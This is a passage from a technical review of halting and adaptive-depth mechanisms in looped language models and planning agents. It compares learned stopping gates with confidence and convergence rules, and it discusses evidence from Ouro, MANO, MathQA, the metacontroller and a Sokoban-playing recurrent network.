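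The study is more informative about what the heads respond to. For BREVO, Moosa and colleagues regressed the expected depth of each answer token on features of the node it names. Some features describe the input's fixed structure, and others describe how far a standard depth-first search would have got by that point. Such a search follows each chain of dependencies to its end before backing up. Each coefficient gives the change in expected depth, in loops, associated with one more unit of a feature, for inputs of the same size.

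| Feature of the node | Early decision | Online halting |
|---|---|---|
| Other answer nodes that depend on it directly (structure) | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Its depth in the search (progress) | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes now ready for listing (progress) | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that become ready because of it (progress) | −0.079 | −0.286 |

The online version responds much more strongly than the early one to all three measures of progress. It responds to structure about as much as the early version does, so it gains sensitivity to the search without losing sensitivity to structure. The two versions differ most clearly in how much they depend on input size. Leaving it out of the regression lowered the explained variance by 28 percentage points for the early version and by 5 for the online one. Moosa and colleagues conclude that early decisions rely on static cues, while online halting follows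 the state of the algorithm.

Their own results on MANO qualify this. While reading the question, the early version spent the most loops on operators that begin the second operand of an earlier operator, and it spent more when the part of the expression just completed was larger. This is also a kind of progress, and the first layers can evidently read it from the text so far. More importantly, none of these features measures whether the current answer is right or would improve. Online halting follows a search, so it isn't just a response to input size. But the benefit of the next loop and the chance that the answer is right could both depend on the state of the search.

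The natural-language results are easier to connect with expected gain. The same group added both kinds of head to a looped language model and tested it on school mathematics problems with zero, one or two extra clauses. With online halting, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 23.0% to 5.1% as clauses were added, while average depth stayed between 4.0 and 4.1 loops. If the halting signal had tracked the chance of solving the problem, the model should have run longer on the harder versions.

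A model that always ran eight loops scored 46.3%, 23.5% and 5.8%, so the additional loops added at most 2.6 percentage points, and less than one point on the harder versions. Depth stayed flat where more depth would barely have raised the score, as the cost trade-off account predicts. However, the comparison is between separately trained models, and the depth is an average over tokens. The adaptive model may have been confident about most individual tokens while heading for a wrong solution, and a signal of next-token confidence would then also have stayed flat.

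### Forced stopping and forced continuation

The most direct test compares the stopping signal with the gain from later steps, using records of every step as in the calibration check. The gain from a given step to a later one is 1 if the later step corrected a wrong answer, −1 if it made a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Jitkrittum and colleagues use this gain as the training label for one of their gain predictors.

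The same label works for testing a halting signal. The tester trains two small predictors on the network's frozen states, one for whether the current answer is right and another for how its correctness changes with more steps. The tester then checks which prediction still explains the signal when the other is held constant. Since a gain can come several steps later, the comparison should include every later step. The predictors also need fresh data. In one experiment by Jitkrittum and colleagues, a gain predictor with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units overfitted its training examples and did badly on new images.

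A cruder test is to shift the stopping point. If the network stops when the expected gain from another step falls below a price, making it stop one step early should lose more accuracy than that price, and making it run one step longer should gain less than that price. If stopping follows confidence, an early stop on inputs like B loses nothing, and an extra step on inputs like D gains 0.09.

The main confound here is the feedback that also affects PonderNet. Steps past the usual stopping points get little training, so the measured gain is partly a result of the stopping rule. When Galashov and colleagues imposed stops at random steps during training, predictions became much worse and the model's own stopping point moved later. They suggest that the additional "don't know" outputs may just reflect the worse predictions, which would support the self-assessment account. But the imposed stops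 changed the predictions at every step, and therefore the gain from waiting, so the experiment can't distinguish between the accounts. Forcing an exit in an already trained network avoids this problem because it doesn't change the training.

Taking more steps can also reduce accuracy. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) calls it overthinking when deeper layers corrupt a prediction that was correct earlier. If accuracy falls after the network's chosen stop, the expected gain there was negative, and stopping was the best choice even at a price of zero. Such a result supports the idea that the signal follows expected gain, but it is not evidence that the signal reflects a price.

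Finally, a forced stop both overrides the signal and removes computation, and any network may get worse with less computation. The tester should therefore remove the same number of steps from other inputs, chosen without regard to the signal, and compare the losses, as Salla and Stepputtis do for control policies. The comparison shows that the signal identified the steps that mattered only if the loss is larger on the inputs where the network would have continued.

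## Comparing a learned gate with simple stopping rules in looped language models

Another way to test a trained halting gate is to replace it with a simple rule, such as a threshold on the output's entropy or a check that the answer has stopped changing. If the rule saves as many loops as the gate at the same accuracy, the gate's stopping behavior is not evidence that the network has a special way of evaluating itself.

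If a simple rule performs as well as a learned gate, that doesn't prove the two compute the same thing, and what the match suggests depends on the rule. Entropy measures ordinary confidence, so a gate that stops no better than an entropy threshold may still track confidence without adding anything to what the output probabilities already show. If a measure of change does as well as the gate, convergence is enough to explain the gate's behavior.

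### The untrained readouts

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compares trained gates with untrained readouts of two kinds, and Pagadala's study uses nearly the same list.

| Readout | What it measures after a loop | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers | Confidence |
| Highest probability | The probability of the top answer | Confidence |
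| Margin | The gap between the two highest output scores | Confidence |
| Divergence between loops | The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this loop's probabilities and the previous loop's | Convergence |
| Score change | The distance between this loop's output scores and the previous loop's | Convergence |
| State change | The distance or angle between this loop's state and the previous loop's | Convergence |

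A confidence rule stops when entropy is low enough, or when the highest probability or its margin over the second highest is high enough. A convergence rule stops when the change between loops is small enough, so it needs at least two loops. The developer must choose a threshold for each rule, usually using questions with known answers.

### Ouro's gate and its two training stages

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models run up to four loops per token. After each loop, a single linear layer computes the same kind of halting signal as PonderNet, and the model exits at the first loop where the cumulative exit probability reaches a threshold the user sets.

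In the first training stage, the gate learns together with the language model. The loss for each token is

p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + … − β·H(p)

where p_t is the probability of exiting at loop t, L_t is the prediction loss there and H(p) is the entropy of the exit distribution. Apart from a constant, this is PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior instead of a geometric one. Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that the loss would not favor any depth, which means that this stage puts no price on computation. The entropy term is there because later loops usually predict a little better. Without it, the same feedback between stopping and training as in PonderNet would push every token to the last loop.

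In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. Its target depends on how much a loop lowered the loss:

I_t = max(0, L_{t−1} − L_t)

target for continuing at loop t = σ(50·(I_t − 0.005))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the loop did not lower the loss, the target is about 0.44. If it lowered the loss by 0.005, the target is 0.5, and if it lowered the loss by 0.1, the target is above 0.99.

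This target fits the cost trade-off account. The constant 0.005 acts as a price per loop, in units of loss. The formula compares it with a gain and does not include whether the answer is right. If the losses in groups A and B of the first invented example stay constant, both groups get the same target of 0.44, although the model is right on 95% of one group and 50% of the other.

The formula also caps the gate's target for exiting at 0.56, even for a token that the model has predicted perfectly since the first loop, because this target is 1 minus the target for continuing. An output of 0.56 is therefore the strongest signal to stop that this stage trains the gate to give, so we shouldn't read it as 56% confidence.

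The target at loop t measures how much that loop improved on the previous one, but the gate has to decide whether to run the next loop. A gate trained this way learns to continue when the latest loop helped, which is a good policy if gains shrink gradually. On an input that improves only after two more loops, it would tend to stop too early, like the myopic rule. The target also treats a loop that made the prediction worse the same as one that changed nothing.

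Ouro's behavior when it generates text is consistent with this target. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Pagadala, 2026) found that the gate fires several loops after the model's top choice for the next token has become fixed, so the gate is not simply detecting that the choice has settled. The loss can keep falling after the top choice is fixed. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the loss falls by about 0.15, or thirty times the threshold, even if that token was already the top choice.

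*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* also tested Ouro with added noise. Strong noise made the output probabilities more certain at every loop, and the top choice settled earlier. A gate that tracked either the output's confidence or its convergence should have signaled earlier exits, but the average exit probability barely changed. This is only suggestive, because strong noise may put the model in states that never occurred in training. The gate did respond somewhat. In the smaller model, the share of tokens with an exit probability above 0.5 at the fourth loop rose from 44–47% with little or no noise to 55–72% with more noise.

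Zhu and colleagues compared the gate with other stopping rules on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Pagadala reports that the trained gate did best at every level of computation, but that stopping when the change in the state fell below a threshold came within one or two percentage points of it. Pagadala also notes that Ouro's released code runs every loop and then chooses which loop's state to use for each token. The savings in the studies below are therefore mostly counts of loops that another implementation could skip.

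### How a gate shapes the states it later judges

In Ouro's first stage, as in PonderNet, the exit probabilities also weight the training loss at each loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* argues that this makes a poor result hard to interpret, because the gate may be selecting the wrong states or its weighting may have left the states poorly trained.

To separate these possibilities, the study trained small looped models on the MANO arithmetic task, using expressions of up to ten operations and at most six loops. The input did not state the expression's length, which the gate could have used as an easy cue to difficulty. Some models were trained jointly with a gate, either a linear layer or a two-layer network. Others had no gate and used the same loss weights for every input, a method the paper calls fixed-prior training. These weights were either equal for all loops or geometric,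 with 0.30 on the first loop, 0.21 on the second and so on, and the remainder on the last.

The table gives the smallest average number of loops needed to reach each accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The fixed-prior models stopped when the margin crossed a threshold chosen on separate data.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
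| Fixed equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Joint, uniform prior | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Joint, uniform prior | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Joint, geometric prior | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Joint, geometric prior | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

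The models without gates did much better, but they differed from the gated models in both their states and their stopping rule, so the table alone doesn't show why. The study therefore froze trained models and fitted new gates to their states. On the states from fixed-prior training, the new gates nearly matched the last loop's accuracy with far fewer loops, and the simple readouts remained competitive with them. On the states from joint training, a new gate did no better than the original one. Evidently, the gates could make good stopping decisions, but joint training had produced worse states for them to choose from.

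Running both models through all six loops confirms this for one pair with geometric weighting. The fixed-prior model got 100.0% of the expressions right after six loops, and still got 100.0% when a threshold on the highest probability stopped it after an average of 1.26 loops. The jointly trained model got 76.1% right after six loops and 75.4% when its gate stopped it after an average of 1.59, so stopping early lost less than one point. The gap of about 24 points between the two models reflects how their states were trained and is hardly any evidence of what the halting signal means.

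A gate could run longer on harder inputs by using information already in the output probabilities, which weakens the common argument that such a gate must be judging its own progress. No part of the fixed-prior models had learned when to stop, yet their output entropy followed difficulty almost perfectly. With equal weights, its rank correlation with the number of operations was 1.00. The output also stayed uncertain for longer on harder expressions when they had more operations than any in the training data.

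Confidence rules worked better than convergence rules on this task. In the fixed-prior model above, a threshold on the divergence between loops needed 2.32 loops for 99.9% accuracy, close to the minimum of two for such a rule. A threshold on the distance between states needed 5.80 loops and reached only 99.5%. The differences were smaller in a check on parity, with strings of up to 40 bits. With equal weights, a threshold on the highest probability reached 99.6% accuracy after 1.30 loops, and a linear gate did so after 1.77.

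### Simple rules on Ouro

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* then tested the released Ouro models, without retraining, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. This is a cleaner comparison of stopping rules because the gate and the readouts choose among the same states. For each of the twelve pairs of model and question set, the paper compared the gate with the best untrained readout.

The readout was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve pairs and used fewer loops in seven, with both advantages in three. The gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops in three other pairs, and in the remaining six the more accurate method used more loops. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the smaller model scored 72.8% with its gate after 3.94 loops and 72.9% with a measure of state change after 3.13. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the larger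 model scored 43.4% with its gate after 3.78 loops and 41.6% with a readout after 2.63.

Neither the gate nor the readouts clearly win, which undermines the claim that the gate uses information the readouts lack. The readouts had an advantage because the paper reports the best of several for each pair. The results also come from single runs, and where the readout was more accurate, it was ahead by at most 0.3 points. The best readout measured change in the state in eight of the twelve pairs and confidence in the other four. So, unlike on MANO, the rule that came closest to the gate was usually a check for convergence.

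### How the choice of threshold can reverse the result

Every stopping rule can be set to balance accuracy and computation in different ways, and most comparisons report only one setting per rule. Pagadala tested whether the way this setting is chosen can determine which rule wins. Pagadala fixed the thresholds, analysis and success criterion in advance, then ran the test once on 8,517 sealed questions, using the smaller Ouro model with one stopping decision per question.

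The main comparison tested Ouro's gate against a trained probe on 4,750 questions from OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. Pagadala chose thresholds on development data in two ways. The lenient method considers thresholds that lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running four loops, and picks the one that skips the most loops. The strict method also requires the upper end of the estimated range for that loss to be at most one point. The table gives the share of the four loops that each rule skipped on the test questions, averaged over the three datasets.

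| How the threshold was chosen | Probe | Gate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.337 | 0.359 | −0.022 (−0.026 to −0.018) |
| Strict | 0.239 | 0.186 | +0.053 (+0.049 to +0.057) |

The difference of 0.053 is about a fifth of a loop per question. It comes mostly from CommonsenseQA, where the probe saved 0.121 more than the gate, compared with about 0.02 on each of the other sets. Counting the estimated computation needed to run the probe reduces its overall advantage to 0.038. The probe also lost more accuracy at the strict thresholds, an average of 0.39 points compared with 0.08 for the gate, so some of its extra saving came from using more of the permitted loss.

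The gate's win under the lenient method is not conclusive either. In five of the six combinations of rule and question set, the chosen threshold lost more than the permitted one point on the test questions. The largest loss was the gate's, at 1.57 points on OpenBookQA. The reversal shows that the method for choosing thresholds can change which rule wins, but not that the gate is better among rules that stay within the limit.

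One possible reason for the reversal is how the strict method treats answers that change. Suppose one stopping rule spoils ten answers in a thousand and corrects five, while another spoils five and corrects none. Both lose half a percentage point of accuracy, but the estimated range is wider for the first because it changes more answers. In an exploratory analysis of development data, Pagadala compared the probe and the gate where each saved 20% of the loops. Stopping early changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% of questions with the probe and 3.3% with the gate, with no clear difference in net loss. Changing fewer answers would help the probe under the strict method, although Pagadala does not claim to have established the cause of the reversal.

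The comparison with untrained readouts matters more for interpreting the signal. Under the strict method, stopping on the divergence between loops saved 0.238, nearly the same as the probe. The difference was 0.00125, with an interval from −0.0041 to +0.0065, so the study did not show that training helped, nor did it prove the two rules equivalent. Pagadala chose to emphasize this comparison only after seeing the test results. The three confidence readouts saved between 0.170 and 0.179, slightly less than the gate.

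However, this comparison favored convergence because Pagadala measures loss relative to the model's own answer after four loops. Stopping on a wrong answer therefore adds no loss if the answer would have stayed wrong. The probe's training label likewise marks stable answers whether they are right or wrong.

This label can differ greatly from correctness. On Social IQa, the probe's early stops lowered accuracy by 3.26 points, and 1,157 of its answers were wrong. At most 145 of those came after the second loop, so at least 1,012 of the 1,785 answers given at that loop, or 57%, were wrong. If the probe's output were confidence in the answer, its threshold of 0.961 would imply that at most 4% were wrong. Ouro's gate stayed within the one-point limit on these questions but saved only 2.8% of the loops.

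Another of Pagadala's exploratory results is more favorable to the gate. On development data, the probe saved 0.053 more than the gate when its inputs included the gate's output, but only 0.021 more when they did not. The gate's output therefore seems to contain information missing from the probe's other inputs, which are mainly measures of current confidence. That information could be about convergence, since the other inputs do not include the change from the previous loop.

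### What different training targets imply

Some gates in looped language models are trained on targets that concern the current answer, and others on targets that concern its improvement. *AdaPonderLM* (Song and colleagues, 2026) trains gates for individual tokens with a penalty on extra steps, and its gates give more steps to tokens with a high prediction loss. The penalty favors the view that the stopping signal reflects a trade-off between improvement and computation. The pattern of steps fits both this view and the view that the signal expresses confidence, since tokens with a high loss also have the most room for improvement.

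*RecurTrace* compares the two kinds of target more directly. It adds loops to a pretrained language model by repeating three of its middle layers, then trains a linear halting head with the rest of the network frozen. To produce the labels, a procedure the paper calls an oracle runs each training example through 16 loops and records the loss at each one. The label at loop t is "continue" if the loss at some later loop is more than 0.01 lower.

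This target is based on expected gain, as in Ouro's second stage, but it uses the gain from all later loops instead of the gain from the last one. It therefore favors continuing through a useless loop if a later one will help. The margin of 0.01 is a one-time penalty for continuing, however many loops follow, so the label doesn't penalize each extra loop. Extra loops are penalized only when the developers choose the stopping threshold, which they set to give the smallest average depth that doesn't harm predictions on held-out data.

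The paper also trained the same head on a different label, adapted from a method called Think-at-Hard. This label is "continue" whenever the current answer is wrong, so the head's ideal output is the probability of an error, or 1 minus confidence. The test used 2,400 MathQA problems and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. All values are averages over three training runs.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops |
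|---|---|---|
| Always two loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Threshold on highest probability | 53.0% | 4.15 |
| Threshold on margin | 54.1% | 5.63 |
| Head trained with a confidence loss | 55.3% | 3.21 |
| Head trained on "the current answer is wrong" | 55.7% | 2.12 |
| Head trained on "a later loop lowers the loss" | 56.9% | 2.04 |

The model solved 30 more problems with the head trained on expected gain than with the head trained on errors, and used slightly fewer loops. This is probably because more loops would not have corrected most of the errors on this test. After two loops, 1,087 answers were wrong, and only 151 of those problems had a right answer at any depth up to 16. The other 936 resemble group B, and training a head to continue on every wrong answer cannot teach it to distinguish them from the 151 that further loops could correct.

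The head trained on expected gain continued past two loops on only about 65 problems, which corrected 56 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. It stopped on more than a thousand wrong answers, including about 95 that it could have corrected by continuing. We would expect these stops from a head that had learned that more loops rarely help, and it would be a mistake to read them as confidence in the answers.

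The evidence is limited because MathQA was the setting with the most room for adaptive depth and the paper reports no significance test between the two trained heads. The main results also depend on a minimum of two loops. Without it, the gain-trained head stopped after an average of 1.06 loops at the same threshold. Raising every run from one loop to two added 114 correct answers, and the head's stopping decisions added another 53.

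The head trained on errors averaged only 2.12 loops, although nearly half of the answers were wrong after two. It stopped this early because the developers chose its threshold to keep runs short, so its exit depth reflects that choice at least as much as its estimate of correctness.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Every stopping rule should choose among the same frozen states. Otherwise, as on MANO, the comparison may measure how well training shaped the states. The rules also need the same minimum and maximum number of loops, and the same unit of decision. A gate trained to decide for each token may do badly when it is used once per question, as Pagadala acknowledges about the Ouro study.

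The untrained readouts should include measures of both confidence and convergence, with thresholds tuned on the same data as the gate's. The MathQA comparison lacks a convergence rule, although the divergence between loops was the strongest untrained readout in Pagadala's study. A tester who reports only the best of several readouts should choose it before opening the test data.

Pagadala recommends reporting results for more than one way of choosing thresholds, along with the selected points and the upper bounds on their losses. At least one test should use questions unlike those in the development data. If a guarantee is needed, a formal procedure such as *Learn then Test* should set the threshold using separate calibration data. Comparing the rules at equal accuracy would also show whether one saves more loops or only accepts more errors.

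These controls test whether a gate is useful for saving computation. A claim that the gate evaluates the model's answers needs a further test. The tester would train two predictors of whether the current answer is right, one using all the untrained readouts and the other using those readouts plus the gate's output. If the second is no better on new questions, there is no sign that the gate holds information about correctness beyond what the readouts provide. Pagadala's removal of the gate from the probe comes closest to this test, but that probe predicts whether the answer will change, so the test for correctness still has to be run.

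## Planning agents that decide how many steps to imagine

In a looped language model, each further step reworks the same state. A planning agent can instead use a step to try an action in a model of the world and record the predicted outcome, which can give it information it did not have before. The agent's final answer is an action, judged by the return, the total reward the agent goes on to collect.

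Both accounts of the halting signal also apply to agents if we replace the chance that an answer is correct with the quality of the chosen action. Expected return alone is a poor measure of a plan's quality, because some tasks have a low return even when the agent solves them perfectly. Suppose that solving a puzzle earns 14 points and each move subtracts 0.1. A perfect solution earns 11 points if it takes 30 moves and 8 if it takes 60, so a plan with an expected return of 8 may be perfect. A better measure is the gap between the plan's return and the best possible return. Further planning can't gain more than this gap, so, as with right-or-wrong answers, the two accounts differ mainly on tasks where the agent's planning can't close it.

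### The metacontroller

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) introduced an agent called the metacontroller and tested it on a spaceship task. The ship must reach its mothership in exactly 11 time steps but can fire its thrusters only once, at the start. Up to five planets bend its path. The agent chooses the direction and strength of the push, and its performance loss measures the ship's final distance from the mothership.

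The metacontroller has four parts. A controller proposes a push, an expert predicts where that push would take the ship, and a memory records the attempt. A manager then decides whether to fire the thrusters or consult an expert again, up to ten times. Hamrick and colleagues tried three experts: an exact simulator, a learned interaction network that predicts the ship's whole path, and a simpler network that predicts only the final position, and predicts it poorly.

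With a single expert, the total loss for an episode is

total loss = performance loss + τ × number of imagined steps

where τ is the price of computation. Only the manager learns from this total. The controller and the memory learn to reduce the performance loss alone, and the experts learn to predict what the ship will do. The manager learns by trial and error, through an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if a low total loss follows it.

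This objective favors the view that the stopping signal weighs the benefit of more computation against the amount used, because the objective applies rational metareasoning and no training label marks a push as good or bad.

The manager's inputs also make it hard to interpret its decision to stop as a simple self-assessment. The manager receives the record of earlier attempts but not the push the controller has just proposed, and no expert has evaluated the push the ship finally makes. The manager could still predict the quality of that push from the earlier attempts, for example if each came closer to the target than the last.

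### Price, difficulty and fixed numbers of steps

For comparison, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents that always imagine a fixed number of steps, from zero to ten. The table gives these agents' average performance loss on scenes with five planets.

| Agent | Performance loss |
|---|---|
| No imagined steps | 0.583 |
| Simple network, best number of steps | 0.375 |
| Interaction network, best number of steps | 0.117 |
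| Exact simulator, best number of steps | 0.068 |

With the two better experts, the loss improved little after two or three steps in scenes with one or two planets, but took at least five to eight steps to level off in scenes with four or five.

Hamrick and colleagues trained metacontrollers with the computation penalty set to zero and to 20 values between 0.00004 and 0.4. With the two better experts, the metacontrollers took fewer steps as the penalty rose. At each penalty, their average number of steps was close to the fixed number that gave the lowest total loss.

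The cost trade-off account predicts this, but the controller trained alongside the manager at every computation penalty, so its pushes may have changed too, as ACT's answers did when its penalty varied. Because the metacontroller's parts learn from separate losses, a tester could easily retrain only the manager. Hamrick and colleagues note that a trained controller can also run with any choices in place of the manager's, which would let a tester force the agent to stop imagining at a chosen step, but they report neither test.

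The metacontroller with the interaction network also took more steps on harder episodes, at every price on computation that Hamrick and colleagues plotted. They measured an episode's difficulty by the loss of the agent that imagines nothing. Imagining could remove most of this difficulty, however. According to the table, imagining with the interaction network cut the average loss by about 80%. The hard episodes therefore resemble group C in the first invented example, on which the two accounts agree.

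At the median across the prices tested, the metacontroller's total loss was 11% lower with the interaction network, and 15% lower with the exact simulator, than that of the best fixed-step agent. The comparison is demanding because the best fixed number of steps was picked separately for each price. At the lowest prices, where saving steps hardly affects total loss, the metacontroller also had a lower performance loss than any fixed-step agent, so its advantage does not come only from saving steps. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that an agent forced to continue after finding a good push has to remember it through the remaining steps, which is harder to learn. Stopping at a good push would then help even without a price on computation, and both the confidence account and the price account predict it.

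The manager's stopping probability is also hard to interpret because Hamrick and colleagues added a bonus for varied choices, with a weight of 0.2, to keep the manager from always acting at once early in training. In a simplified choice between acting now and acting after one useless step, the best policy under such a bonus takes the useless step with probability 1 / (1 + exp(τ/0.2)), where τ is the price of a step. This probability is 0.48 at a price of 0.0134 and still 0.23 at a price of 0.246. A stopping probability near one half could therefore occur even when the push needs no more work. The trained managers did imagine too much at high prices, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

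Experiments with the poor expert could have come close to testing hopeless inputs. The scenes are the same, but imagining with this expert helps much less, so a manager that decides by expected gain should stop early even though the pushes are bad. However, the metacontroller with the poor expert performed badly and erratically, and Hamrick and colleagues left it out of their analysis of stopping.

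A version with two experts gives better evidence about whether the manager weighs gain against price. An estimate of how good the current push is gives no reason to choose one expert over the other, but an estimate of how much each would improve it does. The manager used the interaction network for most of its steps, except in a few cases where that network's price was far higher than the simple network's. This is consistent with weighing gain against price. But a separate manager was trained for each pair of prices, so each may have learned a fixed preference for one expert instead of judging each scene. Only 9% of these two-expert versions had a lower total loss than the best fixed-step agent.

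The study also includes no untrained stopping rules for comparison, although they would be easy to build from the experts' predictions. One rule could stop when the predicted miss is small enough, and another when it has stopped shrinking.

### Imagining before each of several actions

The metacontroller acts once, so its decision to stop is final. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended the design to agents that act several times. At every step, its Imagination-based Planner chooses between acting in the world and imagining an action. After acting, it observes the real result and can imagine again.

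When the planner imagines, it must also choose a state to start from. Pascanu and colleagues compared three strategies:

- In the 1-step strategy, every imagined action starts from the agent's real current state, so the agent compares alternatives for its next move.
- In the n-step strategy, each imagined action starts where the last one ended, which produces a single chain of future moves.
- In the tree strategy, the manager chooses the starting state. In the experiments it could continue from the latest imagined state or go back to the real one.

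In a harder spaceship task with five planets, a penalty for strong thrusts and some randomness in the controls, the agent could fire its thrusters up to three times and imagine up to two steps before each firing. Agents with the 1-step strategy often used the first two firings to reach open space, where gravity is easier to predict, and the last to aim for the mothership. An early action can make later planning easier, and an agent may act while its plan is still poor because later actions can correct the course. So even a perfect estimate of the plan's quality would not by itself determine when to stop imagining.

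The planner's training separates performance from computation in the same way as the metacontroller's. The controller and memory learn only from fuel use and the final distance, while the manager is also penalized for each imagined step. Its objective therefore also favors the view that the stopping signal expresses a price on computation. As the penalty rose, the number of imagined steps fell smoothly from near the maximum of six to zero, and the task loss increased. This increase means that the agents gave up useful steps, because the loss would not have had to rise if they had merely found good actions sooner. A stricter test would still vary the penalty for the manager alone.

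Pascanu and colleagues also used a penalty on imagined steps that changed within an episode, starting at zero before the first action and rising by 0.5 after each action. The n-step strategy had a lower task loss than the 1-step strategy, and the tree strategy had the lowest, especially when the agent could imagine more steps. This schedule could help distinguish the accounts, since an agent that weighs gain against the penalty should do more of its imagining before the first action than it would under a constant penalty. They report the task loss, but not how the timing of the imagined steps changed.

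A preliminary maze experiment shows why the choice of starting state matters. The exit could be in one of several places, and the agent had to imagine routes to find it. Imagining a single move was not enough to distinguish even two possible exits. Imagining one long chain of moves was inefficient with four possible exits because the agent could not go back to try another direction. With the same number of imagined steps available, the tree strategy came about 25% closer to the best possible reward than the other two strategies.

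Pascanu and colleagues also deliberately made the pattern of walls correlate with the number of possible exits, so the manager could learn from the walls how to search. Testing it on a maze that has two exits but walls typical of four would show whether it responds to the search itself or to the maze's appearance. They did not run this test, or test the manager on tasks where imagining does not improve performance.

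### Waiting without a halting head

Some agents seem to take extra time to plan even though they have no halting head. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that runs its three layers three times before every move. It has no manager and no separate model of the world. But its state carries over between moves, so it can compute for longer before an important push by making other moves first.

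Networks of this kind form plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and used probes to read the moves it planned. In one example, the network dropped an appealing but blocked route for a longer one that worked. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, its behavior changed accordingly.

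Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether extra time helped their network by showing it the same position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these "thinking steps" at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. Of all these levels, 6.9% went from failed to solved and 2.2% went from solved to failed. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it placed its first box about four moves too early without them.

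The network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each move. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five moves. When they gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with as many thinking steps as the cycle had moves. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as in the original run for 30 steps or more, so the cycles evidently mattered because they gave the network time to compute.

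On hard levels, the researchers then used a probe to compare the plan during cycles with the plan at the same move number in other episodes. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted box moves that were right with the share of actual moves that the probe predicted.

| Measure | Cycles | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan (at the start of cycles) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 score per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
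| Growth of the plan per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network "paces" to gain time for planning and that training encourages this behavior. The evidence is good, although some cycles may be accidental.

### Does waiting show that the agent assesses its plan?

The table is weaker evidence of self-assessment than it may seem, because the F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later did, not with a correct solution. A low score means the plan was incomplete or about to change. A network that committed early to a bad plan and followed it would have a high score. The measurements are therefore consistent with an agent that waits while its plan is unsettled, whether or not anything in the network evaluates the plan. The comparison also controls for move number but not for level, so cycles may simply be more common on levels where plans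 take longer to form.

Some cycles may occur because the agent's plan keeps changing and switches the direction of its next move, rather than because the agent decides to wait. In a hand-made level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Extra thinking steps would remove such cycles by letting the plan settle before the agent moves.

The network is trained to maximize return, and every wasted move lowers return, so training favors waiting when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a wait makes up for its 0.1-point penalty if it raises the chance of finishing by one percentage point (ignoring the delay to later rewards). The objective doesn't require the agent to estimate this gain each time it waits. Training could instead produce a habit of waiting in positions where waiting usually helped.

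To test whether the waiting was deliberate, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still, at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1. At lower penalties, the agents stood still more often and walked in cycles less, which counts against the view that most cycles are accidents. But total waiting time stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the agents were simply weighing the benefit of waiting against the penalty, they should have waited more when the penalty was lower.

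The discount on later rewards may explain part of this. Training reduces the value of a reward by 3% for every step of delay, so a finishing reward 30 steps away is worth about 4 points, and one more step takes off another 0.12. Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore lowers the total loss from waiting one more step only from about 0.22 to 0.17. If the benefit of waiting also drops sharply once the plan is complete, the total waiting time would hardly change. The experiment shows that the penalty affects how the agent waits, but leaves open whether it affects how long the agent waits.

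The network has one trained form of self-assessment, an output called the critic that predicts the return. It helps with training but doesn't choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the critic's value from the network's state almost perfectly, but found no separate values for competing plans. They suspect the readout mostly counts the squares the agent will step on, which would make it a measure of the plan's length more than its soundness. They did not test whether the agent waits when the critic's value is low. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle worked poorly, with an F1 score of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

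*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same network forms its plan, and makes a better test possible. Particular parts of the network's state, called path channels, store the planned direction of movement on each square. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a wall blocks a route, a negative signal travels back along it, and when two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network can therefore reject bad routes piece by piece, without an overall score for the plan. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first; the strength of a route does not reflect its length.

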